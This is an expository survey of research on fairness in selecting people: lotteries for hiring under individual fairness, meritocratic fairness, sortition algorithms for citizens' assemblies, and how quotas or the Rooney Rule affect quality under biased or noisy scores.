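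A method that judges people fairly one at a time can become unfair when places are limited. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) starts with a classifier that accepts each person u with probability sᵤ, independently of everyone else, and assumes that these probabilities are individually fair. Suppose ten equally good candidates each have a 50 percent probability, and there is one vacancy. If the employer considers them in order of application and stops at the first acceptance, the first candidate has a 50 percent chance of getting the job and the tenth has about 0.1 percent. People with friends at the company often hear about a vacancy first, so the order may favor them.

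Dwork and Ilvento's simplest remedy is *permute-then-classify*:

1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Apply the classifier to each in turn and take those it accepts, until the places are full.
3. If the number of people left ever equals the number of places left, take them all.

This is fair because any order is as likely as the same order with u and v swapped. In the swapped order, v stands where u stood, so u's chance in the original order and v's chance in the swapped one can differ only because the classifier treats the two people differently. Dwork and Ilvento prove that these two chances never differ by more than |sᵤ − sᵥ|, and averaging over all orders preserves this limit.

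The method works poorly if the classifier accepts too few people. With 1,000 candidates, 100 places and a classifier that accepts 1 percent, only about nine people get in through the classifier. The other 91 get in because they happened to be at the end of the list.

Dwork and Ilvento's other remedy, *weighted sampling*, avoids this problem. It gives every possible set of k people a probability proportional to the sum of its members' values of s. This is fair as long as the classifier would accept at least one person on average. Dwork and Ilvento say the method requires a lot of computation because there are so many sets, but we can get the same probabilities more easily by drawing one person with probability proportional to s, then filling the other places from the remaining people with equal chances.

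The shortcut also shows that only one place depends on the scores. Suppose the classifier's probabilities for the pool of ten rise evenly from 0.2 for the person who scored 60 to 0.9 for the person who scored 95. Weighted sampling then gives the best candidate a 44 percent chance of selection and the worst 36 percent. The total score of those selected averages 315.6, hardly better than with a plain lottery.

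Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2022), in *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, look for the fair lottery with the highest value. They choose the chances pᵢ to

maximize Σ pᵢsᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ ≤ k and |pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ |sᵢ − sⱼ| for every pair.

The solution is to shift every s up or down by the same amount until the chances add up to k, keeping each chance between 0 and 1. The employer does not need to know the distances D, because any limit that the classifier's probabilities satisfy also holds for the new chances. In the pool of ten, the values of s add up to 5.64 and there are four places, so everyone loses 0.164. This produces the lottery in the table with an average total of 336.1.

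The employer still has to draw exactly four people with these chances. The method takes two candidates at a time and tosses a weighted coin. If their chances add up to 1 or less, one candidate gets the sum and the other drops to 0. If they add up to more than 1, one candidate's chance rises to 1 and the other gets the remainder. The coin is weighted to keep each person's average chance unchanged, and the process repeats until four people are at 1 and the rest are at 0.

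Bairaktari and colleagues compare the methods on three candidates with s values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, competing for two places.

| Method | Chance for the strongest | Chance for each of the others | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 67% | 67% | 1.33 |
| Weighted sampling | 75% | 63% | 1.38 |
| Permute-then-classify | 92% | 54% | 1.46 |
| Bairaktari and colleagues | 100% | 50% | 1.50 |

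Dwork and Ilvento expected weighted sampling to choose better people than permute-then-classify, but here it does worse.

### Unknown numbers and quotas

If candidates arrive one at a time in random order and the employer knows how many will come, it can run permute-then-classify without the shuffle. If the order may be the worst possible, the employer can still be fair by choosing k positions in the queue at random beforehand, but this is no better than a plain lottery.

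Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method can guarantee fairness to each individual if the employer must fill k places, must answer everyone on the spot, and also does not know how many people will come. Because only k people might come, the employer has to accept each of the first k. Anyone who arrives after them has no chance, however similar they are to the people accepted.

Bairaktari and colleagues get around this by letting the employer keep some candidates on hold. Their method groups candidates whose values of s lie within ε of each other and treats everyone in a group alike. It can exceed the fairness limit by ε, and keeps at most 2k + 1/ε people on hold. With ten places and ε = 0.01, that is up to 120 people. The guarantee on quality is weak at this size, because the total may fall short of the best fair lottery by up to 2.1 and no total can exceed 10.

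Quotas can make individual fairness impossible even when the employer sees all the candidates before choosing. Suppose there are ten places, five people in group A and 25 in group B, and each member of A has five equally talented counterparts in B. If half the places must go to group A, every member of A is certain of a place, while members of B have a 20 percent chance on average. At least one member of B therefore has a chance at least 80 percentage points lower than that of an equally talented member of A. An employer could run permute-then-classify separately in each group, but that would be fair only between members of the same group.

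### Fair steps in an unfair process

Candidates usually face more than one decision, and decisions that are fair individually can be unfair in combination. Suppose two students apply to the same five colleges, and each college admits the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1, a gap that is fair given their qualifications. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 67 and 41 percent, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 26. With 50 colleges, it would shrink to less than one point because both would almost certainly get in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento show that the problem cannot arise when every applicant already has at least an even chance of one acceptance and at least an even chance at each additional college.

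Competition between different tasks has a similar effect. Suppose an employer would show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5, but a seller of household goods outbids the employer 60 percent of the time for one of them, a new parent, and 10 percent of the time for the other. The new parent then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2, and the other person with probability 0.45. A website can prevent this by choosing one advertiser at random for each viewer and letting only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement, but the website then shows fewer advertisements overall.

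*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Two equally good candidates may have the same chance of being hired, but if the company always puts one of them on a team with someone stronger, that person will never be promoted. This can happen even when the company means well, for example if it puts every minority recruit on a team with an experienced mentor. Separate audits of hiring and promotion would miss the problem, because the two candidates had equal chances of being hired and the best performer on each team was promoted.

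Equal average chances of promotion may not be enough either. In one example, Danielle joins a team where she has a 70 percent chance of promotion. Charlie has a 70 percent chance of joining a team where promotion is certain and a 30 percent chance of joining one where it is impossible. Their overall chances are equal, but Charlie knows from the day he is hired whether he will be promoted, and Danielle does not.

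The company could avoid these problems by designing hiring and promotion together, but then it couldn't change its promotion policy without redesigning its hiring. Dwork and colleagues instead have the company specify a range of promotion rules it might use later. Two teams are of the same kind if every rule in that range would treat a member similarly in either team. The company then hires so that similar people have similar chances of joining each kind of team, which makes the hiring step fair under any rule in the range.

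### Better than others in the same field

Meritocratic fairness requires the better candidate to have the better chance of selection, whereas individual fairness only limits how much chances may differ. Kearns and colleagues study meritocratic fairness for candidates from different fields, measuring quality by the share of a candidate's own field that scores lower. The employer cannot observe this share directly, since the best of 50 applicants this year might be only the fifth best in a typical year.

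The employer selects k of n applicants, and the smallest field has m applicants. The best possible set falls short of the top percentile by about k/2n on average. Kearns and colleagues call any further loss of quality *regret*. The table gives their results for fields of broadly similar size, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| When fairness is judged | Regret if fairness is exact | Regret if fairness is approximate |
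|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | About 1/n, if the fields are equal in size | About 1/n, if the fields are equal in size |
| Ex interim | Does not shrink as the pool grows | About √k/n |
| Ex post | Impossible | About √k/n, with ex post fairness only within each field |

Ex ante fairness is easy to achieve when the fields are equal in size, because the employer can take the people who rank highest among applicants in their own field. Ex post fairness is impossible to achieve because it requires the employer to identify the true best k candidates from a sample.

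Exact ex interim fairness requires that, in almost every pool, no candidate has a better chance of selection than a truly better one, which rules out almost any use of the scores. Suppose scores in each of two fields follow a normal distribution with an unknown average. With m applicants from each field, the employer can estimate each average only to within about 1/√m. An applicant from one field who looks slightly better than one from the other may therefore be slightly worse, so the rule has to give both the same chance. The second applicant must in turn have the same chance as someone slightly weaker in the first field, and so on down the list. In a large pool, this gives nearly everyone the same chance, so the employer has to run something close to a lottery, and the average quality of those selected is near the 50th percentile. The proof applies when the number of places grows faster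 than the square root of the pool size.

A small relaxation breaks the chain. Approximate fairness allows a worse candidate's chance to exceed a better one's, but by no more than a factor of e^ε. Kearns and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm called FairTop:

1. For each candidate, estimate from the pool the share of their field that is better.
2. Divide this share by its margin of error.
3. Add random noise to each result and take the k lowest.

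After the division, a truly better candidate's figure almost never exceeds a worse one's by more than 1. The noise is large enough that a difference of 1 changes the chances by at most a factor of e^ε. As the pool grows, the margins of error shrink and real differences become larger relative to the noise, so quality approaches the best possible. A variant adds noise to each field's cut-off instead of to each candidate. It never selects a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same field, but the number of people selected is only approximately k.

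In simulations with 100 applicants from one field, 50 from another and 15 places, FairTop with ε = 10 never gave a worse candidate more than 1.56 times a better one's chance. The theorem guarantees only that this ratio stays below about 22,000, which is of little use for a pool this small. The loss of quality was considerable, with regret of about 0.20 (20 percentiles), compared with about 0.45 for a plain lottery.

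### When merit depends on who else is chosen

All these methods assume that a candidate has a quality of their own. Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2022), in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, consider teams whose members affect each other's usefulness. They measure merit by *expected marginal contribution*, the average gain from making sure that person i is in the selected set:

EMCᵢ = Σ π(a) × [U(a + i) − U(a)],

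where π(a) is the probability that the employer's policy selects set a, and U(a) is that set's utility.

In their example, a company wants a team of two engineers. Alice and Bob together are worth 2, Alice and Carlos are worth 1, and so are Carlos and David. Every other set is worth nothing. The *Shapley value*, a standard measure from game theory, averages a person's contribution over all possible sets, regardless of which sets the company is likely to pick. It gives Alice 1/6, Bob and Carlos 0, and David −1/6.

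If the company instead never picks David without Alice, and gives all the remaining sets equal probability, the expected marginal contributions become 3/12 for Alice, 1/12 for Bob, −1/12 for Carlos and −2/12 for David. The new policy changes who deserves a place. Bob moves ahead of Carlos because part of Carlos's value depended on David, whom the company now picks less often.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a policy meritocratic if it meets two conditions. Guaranteeing any one more person a place must not raise the expected utility. And if one person is more likely to be selected than another, selecting the first without the second must be worth at least as much as the reverse. Any policy that always picks the same best set meets both conditions, however close the runner-up was. Always picking Carlos and David also meets them, because no single addition or swap improves that team, even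 though the pair is worth half as much as Alice and Bob. A meritocratic policy could therefore exclude Alice.

They tested the idea on simulated applicants to a five-year master's program at a Norwegian university, based on real records from 2017 to 2020. In the simulation, the university used data on 5,000 past students to predict grades, then chose among 200 applicants, aiming for a class with good results in three compulsory courses. Policies that could set each applicant's chance of admission separately had the highest utility and came close to meeting both conditions. Applying a single formula to everyone's school grades did much worse and often gave better chances to applicants who would contribute less. A plain lottery had the lowest utility.

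Requiring the selection rates of men and women to be within 10 percentage points of each other lowered the utility of every method except the plain lottery, and made those methods favor lower contributors more often. The greedy algorithm lost the most utility, partly because it adds people one at a time and can stop too early under such a constraint. The results are averages over only five simulated datasets, and merit here means only what the university's utility function rewards.

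### Lotteries for citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people, chosen partly by lottery, who discuss a public question and recommend policy. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, but typically only 2 to 5 percent volunteer, and graduates are more likely to volunteer than others. To make the panel resemble the population, organizers set minimum and maximum numbers of members from groups defined by features such as gender, age and education.

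These quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of ten must have five graduates and five others. Graduates then have an average chance of about 6 percent, and the others have an average chance of 25 percent. But much of the inequality in real assemblies was avoidable. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) studied an older method called LEGACY in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. LEGACY added people to the panel one by one and tried to avoid breaking a quota later. It gave some volunteers almost no chance, especially those with several features that were over-represented among the volunteers.

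Their own method, LEXIMIN, chooses a lottery over complete panels, each of which meets every quota. The method makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. There are too many panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then uses integer programming to find the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it, and repeats until no other panel would improve it.

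| Organizer | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | At most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Across ten real assemblies, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 percent of the average chance. Under LEGACY, typically almost half the volunteers had a chance below that minimum, and the least favored typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance. Even if people with over-represented features volunteer more often, that can't make up for so low a chance. They would have to volunteer 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average rate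 of volunteering is at least 2 percent.

The organizers of an assembly in Michigan used LEXIMIN in a public draw. They numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and drew three digits from lottery machines. Each volunteer could check their own chance of selection by looking up how many of the panels they were on.

Many different lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance of selection as LEXIMIN does, and which of these LEXIMIN produces is an accident of the algorithm. Its lottery typically uses only a few panels, so some volunteers may almost always be selected together, or never together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes choosing with equal probability among all panels that meet the quotas. This is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, which is easy to explain but would take far too long in practice. The paper's faster algorithm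 has the same effect and could handle 78 of 86 real cases. Its panels tended to include more varied combinations of features than those from methods like LEXIMIN, but individual chances were less equal. A second version keeps individual chances close to any chosen targets and makes the lottery as random as those targets allow.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) counts a lottery as more equal if the lowest chance of selection among volunteers is higher and the highest chance is lower. The highest chance matters because unequal chances can tempt volunteers to misreport their features. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies an earlier stage, the choice of which towns receive invitations, because people whose town is left out have no chance of selection, however fair the final draw is.

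*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2025) assumes that organizers can draw a panel of k people directly from a population of n, so everyone can have exactly the same chance of selection, k/n. A plain lottery would give everyone that chance, but it might leave out a whole group. Quotas protect only the groups that organizers list, so a panel can meet its quotas for income, race and gender without including any high-income Black women.

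Ebadian and Micha instead measure how similar people are and give every group, listed or not, a claim to its share of the seats. A panel is ideal if no group could use its share to choose representatives who are closer to all its members. Their method gives everyone an equal chance of selection and guarantees that no group could use its seats to make every member more than six times closer to their representatives. They also prove that no equal-chance method can guarantee a factor below two, so none can ensure that every panel is ideal.

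Like the hiring lotteries, the assembly methods benefit from judging fairness by each person's chance of selection instead of by the outcome. Becker, Kodric and Vinci (2026), in *Greedily Maximizing Ex-Ante Fairness*, study this advantage in a general setting that also covers matching and the spread of information in social networks.

### Do lotteries turn away better candidates?

An employer who hires by lottery will sometimes reject the best applicant. In the pool of ten, if two applicants' chances of selection can differ by at most 2 percentage points for each point between their scores, the person who scored 95 has a 26 percent chance of rejection. That person could fairly complain if they were rejected and someone who scored 60 got a place.

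The loss is much smaller if the lottery covers only close cases. If candidates' chances can differ by up to 10 percentage points per point of score, the three best candidates are certain of a place, and those with 84, 80 and 78 draw lots for the fourth. The average loss is 1.5 points out of 357. The employer has to decide how large a difference in score should be decisive, but using a strict cut-off also involves that decision, because it treats every difference as decisive.

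Defenders of lotteries also point out that the people with the highest scores are often not the best candidates. In the simulations by Kearns and colleagues, selecting the 15 applicants who ranked highest within their own fields missed at least one of the true best 15 in about 87 percent of trials. This weakens the employer's case for treating the ranking as certain, but it does not make a lottery more accurate. Selecting the 15 highest-ranked applicants still gave higher average quality than FairTop did.

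Lotteries can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. As de Azevedo and Gölz explain, the political philosophers Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone value lotteries for keeping bad reasons out of a choice between equally acceptable options. An employer who chooses by hand between candidates who scored 84 and 80 may be swayed by an accent or a shared hobby, and a lottery prevents that. The argument supports drawing lots among near-equals, but it doesn't justify including someone who is clearly weaker. It fits citizens' assemblies best, because their organizers do not rank volunteers by ability and consider any panel that meets the quotas acceptable.

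## Do fairness constraints raise or lower the quality of those selected?

If the scores are accurate, a fairness constraint cannot raise the total quality of the people selected. An employer without the constraint could already pick any group that meets it, and would do so if that group were the best. The same holds on average if each score equals the candidate's expected quality, given everything the employer knows. A constraint can therefore raise expected quality only by offsetting an error that the employer has not corrected.

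Researchers usually express the price of fairness as a fraction:

price = (best total − best total under the constraint) ÷ best total.

In the pool of ten, requiring two Bs lowers the top four's total score by 6 points out of 357, or 1.7 percent. This percentage depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 60 from every score leaves the differences between candidates unchanged, but the loss becomes 6 points out of 117, or 5.1 percent. The loss can also be measured against a lottery. Four people drawn at random would total 312.8 on average, so selecting by score gains the employer 44.2 points, and the constraint removes 13.6 percent of that gain. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies measure quality in the same way.

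### Measured losses when the scores are taken as given

*Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) reports large losses in total score in two datasets. One contained 5,110 people from a US survey of medical spending, scored by how often they had used medical care. Requiring roughly proportional numbers from eight racial groups and two age groups at every point in the ranking lowered the total score of lists of 20 to 100 people by 28 to 34 percent. The other dataset contained 51 computer science departments, scored by number of publications. Requiring minimum numbers from each region and department size category lowered the total score of lists of 8 to 16 departments by 11 to 20 percent.

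Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss in four programs that choose whom to help:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of being jailed in a Kansas county
- safety inspections of rental housing in San Jose
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- assistance for 1,000 school projects that might not attract enough donations

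The study measured quality as the share of selected cases that turned out to have the problem the program was looking for. It imposed equal opportunity by giving each group its own cut-off. Before the change, among people who would go on to be jailed, the jail program's models selected white people at a rate 50 percent higher than others. The disparity in the student program was as large as 250 percent. Equalizing these rates lowered quality by an average of 0.06 percentage points across the models tested for the jail program, and none of the four programs had an appreciable loss.

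The two studies' results probably differ partly because of what each study counts. In the jail program, each person counts as one or zero, and each group has many people just below the cut-off who are almost as likely to need help. In the medical survey, a few people with very high scores can make up much of the total, so replacing one of them lowers it sharply. The survey rankings also had to satisfy far more constraints. Rodolfa and colleagues caution that programs with more places might have larger losses because they may need bigger changes to their cut-offs.

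### Who bears the loss?

A small overall loss can still fall heavily on particular people. Yang and colleagues give an example with twelve candidates for a committee of four.

| | Men's scores | Women's scores |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. The highest-scoring committee that meets these requirements contains both white men, the Black woman with 90 and the Asian woman with 86. Its total score is 373, compared with 388 for the top four scorers. It includes the two best men and the two best white candidates, but it leaves out the two best women, both Black men and both Asian men while including lower-scoring candidates of the same sex or race.

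This happens because a Black woman counts toward the requirements for both women and Black candidates. Choosing her frees a place for another high-scoring white man. When groups do not overlap, the greedy method always takes the best members of each group, so this problem does not arise.

Another permitted set contains the white man with 99, the white woman with 96, a Black man with 91 and the Asian woman with 86. Its total score is only one point lower, and it includes the best woman and one of the two best Black candidates. But it leaves out the white man with 98 while including a man with 91, and it still leaves out the woman with 95 while including one with 86.

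Yang and colleagues measure this unfairness within groups by dividing the lowest accepted score in a group by the highest rejected one, with a maximum of 1. For women, this value improves only from 0.90 in the first set to 0.91 in the second. For their other measure, they go down the group's list and, at each selected member, divide the total score of those selected so far by the total for everyone in the group so far. The lowest of these ratios is the result, and for women it improves from 0.32 to 0.40.

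In the medical survey, some groups scored below 0.1 on both measures. Young people and American Indians had the lowest values, because a young American Indian could meet two floors at once. Yang and colleagues then used integer programming to raise the lowest values first, as LEXIMIN does with chances of selection for citizens' assemblies. This lowered the total score further, by 1 to 7 percent in the survey and by up to 9 percent for the departments.

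### When the scores understate one group

Suppose everyone in group B of the pool of ten is 10 percent better than their score. The Bs' true qualities are then 96.8, 85.8, 77 and 66. The top four by score have a total true quality of 365.8. Requiring two Bs raises the total to 367.6, because the B who scored 78 is better than the A who scored 84. This happens only if the Bs are more than 7.7 percent better than their scores. Requiring three Bs would lower the total to 354.6, so even a constraint that corrects a real bias can lower quality if it requires too many Bs.

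A constraint is useful when an employer suspects that its scores are biased but cannot measure or remove the bias. An employer who knew the size of the error could correct the scores instead. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study this situation for the *Rooney Rule*, which requires at least one finalist for a job to come from an underrepresented group. The name comes from a National Football League policy for hiring head coaches.

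The model has n applicants from group A and αn from group B, where α is at most 1. Each applicant has a hidden potential, such as the number of citations they will receive over their career. Potentials in both groups follow the same power law, in which the chance of having a potential of at least t is t^(−(1+δ)). A small δ means a few people are far better than the rest. The committee estimates potential correctly for group A but divides it by a bias factor β for group B, then picks the k applicants with the highest estimates as finalists. If all k are from group A, the Rooney Rule requires the committee to replace the lowest-ranked finalist with the highest-ranked applicant from group B.

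The rule helps if that B has more potential on average than the A they replace, given that the committee preferred the A. For two finalists and a large pool, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this happens exactly when φ is greater than 1, where

φ = α^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−d) × (1 + d/(1 + c))] ÷ [d × (1 + c)^(−1−d)],

with d = δ/(1 + δ) and c = αβ^(−(1+δ)).

The quantity c is the number of Bs who appear to exceed a given high standard for every A who does. The ratio φ is the average potential of the B brought in divided by that of the A sent away, so the swap raises average potential when φ is above 1. With groups of equal size and δ = 1, φ is 0.66 without bias (β = 1) and 1.05 when β is 2. It passes 1 when β is about 1.85.

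The model also shows how often the rule changes the shortlist and how much it changes the total potential of the two finalists. The last column of the table assumes instead that the low scores are accurate and the Bs have less potential.

| Factor by which B's scores are lower | Chance that the rule changes the shortlist | φ if the cause is bias | Change in total potential if the cause is bias | Change if the scores are accurate |
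|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.66 | −2.9% | −2.9% |
| 2 | 64% | 1.05 | +0.8% | −10.2% |
| 4 | 89% | 1.41 | +10.3% | −19.1% |

The committee sees the same scores under either explanation, so it cannot tell from the scores whether the rule will help. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that potentials have the same distribution in both groups, partly because in many settings the real differences seem small compared with the effects of bias. Their conclusion that the rule can raise quality depends on this assumption.

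Even when the rule helps, it corrects only part of the error. A bias factor of 2 lowers the total potential of the finalists by about 5 percent, and the rule recovers about a seventh of that loss. When the rule changes the shortlist, it brings in a better candidate 61 percent of the time.

Whether the rule raises quality also depends on the shape of the distribution of potentials. If the committee ranks every A above every B, the rule replaces the second-best of n As with the best of αn Bs. With δ = 1, this raises quality on average if there is more than one B for every four As. When α is 0.3 and β is 10, the rule helps at δ = 1 but not at δ = 0.5. A smaller δ spreads potentials more widely, so bias changes the ranking less often, and an A whom the committee prefers is more likely to be truly better.

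Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula is accurate to within about 1 percent for n = 50. They also prove that if the rule helps with k finalists, it helps with k + 1. If potential has an upper limit and the groups are equal in size, the rule helps with two finalists in any large enough pool, whatever the bias. But the gain can be tiny. If potentials are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 people averages 0.99 and the second-best 0.98.

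Bias can affect who gets hired much more than it affects average quality. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) models hiring by panels and by a series of hurdles. The favored group's share of hires was about 1.6 times its share of applicants when interviewers shared a bias, but the ratio was close to 1 across all employers when biases varied between interviewers. Yet in panels, shared bias lowered the average true quality of hires by only about half a percentage point more than varied biases did. In hurdles, the difference was less than a third of a point.

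### Larger quotas, rankings and overlapping groups

When there are many places, a proportional quota can correct far more of the bias than a rule about one finalist. Suppose two groups of 500 have the same distribution of true quality and are competing for 100 places. The 100 best candidates will usually include close to 50 from each group. If the scores rank people correctly within each group, selecting the 50 top scorers from each gives nearly the best possible set, however large the bias between the groups.

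Elisa Celis, Anay Mehrotra and Nisheeth Vishnoi extended the model to rankings in 2020. They proved that a suitable floor for a single affected group makes the expected true quality nearly as high as it would be without bias (described in Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, 2022). For rankings with several overlapping groups, floors that undo the bias always exist, but calculating them requires the true qualities, which the decision maker cannot see.

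Mehrotra and colleagues study people who face more than one bias. In their basic model, the biases multiply, so an employer that halves the scores of women and of group B divides the scores of women in group B by four. Suppose the employer has 20 places and 100 candidates in each of the four combinations of gender and group, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each combination.

| Floors | Who gets the places | True quality, as a share of the best possible |
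|---|---|---|
| None | 20 men from group A | 92.0% |
| Ten women and ten Bs | 10 men from A and 10 women from B | 97.1% |
| Five from each combination | 5 from each | 99.6% |

With separate floors for women and for members of group B, the employer meets both by selecting ten women from group B. It gives the other places to men from group A, so it selects no women from A or men from B. The same shortcut caused unfairness within groups on the twelve-candidate committee, but here it also lowers true quality.

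Mehrotra and colleagues prove that floors on single attributes, even the best ones, can leave the employer with as little as 8/9 of the quality it could have reached without bias. Nearly proportional floors for every combination of attributes recover almost all of that quality, and the employer can set them without knowing the size of the bias. These results assume that true quality has the same distribution in every combination. The floors also require enough people in each combination for a proportional share to be meaningful.

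### Can a constraint reduce the bias itself?

An employer that interviews more people from group B may learn that it has underrated them. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) models a panel that picks k of n candidates in each round and then learns how good its picks really are. If they are better than it expected, its average bias falls in the next round.

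Without a rule, the panel rarely picks anyone from the affected group, so it learns little and the bias falls at a rate roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of candidates. If the panel must include at least ℓ people from the group in a shortlist of k, the rate is roughly proportional to 1/(k − ℓ + 1), regardless of n. For a shortlist of four from 100 candidates with one reserved place, these quantities are 1/100 without the rule and 1/4 with it, but the actual speeds also depend on constants that the formulas leave out.

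Under the model's assumptions, the rule cannot make bias worse. The panel never overrates the affected group, so each round can only show that the group's members are as good as expected or better. The result might differ if the group's true quality were lower on average, or if the panel remembered disappointing hires more than good ones.

Celis and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which people repeatedly chose colored tiles. The displayed values understated the tiles of one color, and participants learned the true values after each round. Those who had to pick at least one tile of that color chose more of them than the rule required, and more than participants with no rule did. The total value of their choices was not much lower. The experiment shows that people can learn from this kind of feedback, but tiles do not evoke the social prejudices that the rule is meant to overcome.

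Aminian and colleagues also distinguish an employer's immediate estimates from candidates' true qualities. In their simulated searches, a parity requirement partly corrected for biased signals. They cite evidence that people from higher social classes often do better in interviews because they have more resources to prepare, so interviews can understate the quality of candidates from lower classes.

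### When the scores are noisier for one group

Scores can be correct on average for both groups but less reliable for one of them. For example, a recruiter may find it harder to judge candidates from foreign universities. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) calls this *differential variance* and compares an employer who ignores the difference in reliability with one who corrects for it.

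Suppose true quality in both groups is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group A's scores are exact, while group B's contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. An employer who knows this will move each group B candidate's score halfway toward the mean, so a group B candidate who scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The table shows the results when the groups are equal in size and the employer selects 10 percent of all candidates.

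| Method | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest scores | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.39 |
| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Take the highest expected quality | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.53 |

The employer who takes the highest scores selects too many Bs, because some of them score well by luck, while the one who corrects for noise selects few, because even a B's high score is weak evidence of high quality. The economist Edmund Phelps used similar reasoning in 1972 to explain how employers could pay groups different wages even if the groups were equally productive on average. Equal selection rates raise quality by 8 percent for the employer who ignores the noise and lower it by 2 percent for the one who corrects for it.

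Emelianov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any difference in noise if true quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups. The only exception is when the employer selects exactly half the candidates, since all three methods then select the same people. They also prove an upper limit on the loss for the employer who corrects for noise. In the example, this limit is 15 percent, while the actual loss is 2 percent.

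The constraint may therefore help a different group from the one people expect. If recruiters have less experience with a minority, they are less certain about its candidates. Requiring equal selection rates takes places away from the minority if recruiters ignore this extra uncertainty, and gives it more places if they correct for it.

Noise and bias together can reverse the result. Suppose the scores for group B are also half a point too low. Equal rates still raise quality for the employer that takes the highest scores if it selects fewer than about 11 percent of candidates. But if it selects 25 percent, equal rates lower the average quality slightly, from 1.09 to 1.08. At 25 percent, the bias more than offsets the advantage that noise gives to group B, so the employer already selects somewhat fewer Bs than As, as it would if it corrected for the noise.

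Emelianov and colleagues tested the theory with the results of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam. They treated the exam grades as true quality and added random errors, which were larger for women. When the errors for women were much larger than those for men, selecting men and women at equal rates raised quality by up to about 20 percent compared with taking the highest scores. When the errors were similar, equal rates lowered quality by about 2 percent for small selections, because more men had very high grades. The errors were artificial, so the test does not show whether real exams are less reliable for women.

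### Fairness at every stage

Employers often use résumés to choose whom to interview, then use the interviews to choose whom to hire. A rule can require equal selection rates at both stages or only among the final hires. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) compares the best results under these two requirements. It defines the *price of local fairness* as the share of hires who succeed when only the final selection must be fair, divided by the share when every stage must be fair.

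Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for 20 jobs, and the employer can interview 40 applicants. The résumé shows whether an applicant has a certificate, which 30 people in group A and 10 in group B have. People with the certificate succeed 80 percent of the time, and those without it succeed 40 percent of the time.

If only the final hires need to be balanced, the employer can interview everyone with a certificate and hire ten people from each group. It expects 16 successes, but it interviews 30 percent of As and only 10 percent of Bs.

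If both stages must be balanced, the result depends on whether the résumé shows the applicant's group. An employer who can see the group interviews 20 people from each, including all the Bs with certificates. It can still hire 20 people with certificates, so it loses nothing. An employer who cannot see the group must give people with and without certificates the same chance of an interview, because any preference for certificates would favor group A. On average, its 40 interviews include six As and two Bs with certificates. It then expects 11.2 successes, so the price of local fairness is 16 ÷ 11.2, or 1.43.

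Emelianov and colleagues found the same pattern in three datasets on income, criminal records and credit, where the price reached 1.6. They describe this as a 60 percent reduction in the share of successes, but a ratio of 1.6 is a 37.5 percent reduction. The price was generally lower when group membership was visible at the first stage. However, when only the final selection had to be fair, making group membership visible at the first stage led to larger gaps in selection rates at that stage, up to about 60 percentage points.

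An employer who wants good hires without large gaps at the first stage therefore has two reasonable options. It can reveal group membership from the start and require fairness at every stage, or hide it at first and require fairness only at the end. None of the datasets came from a real two-stage selection. The researchers divided the information into stages and assumed that the decision maker knew exactly how that information related to success.

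### Short-term and long-term prices

Selection can change people's later quality. A loan may help someone build a good credit record, and a university place may improve a graduate's prospects. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) study a lender whose customers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. Their fairness condition limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the lender chooses whom to lend to.

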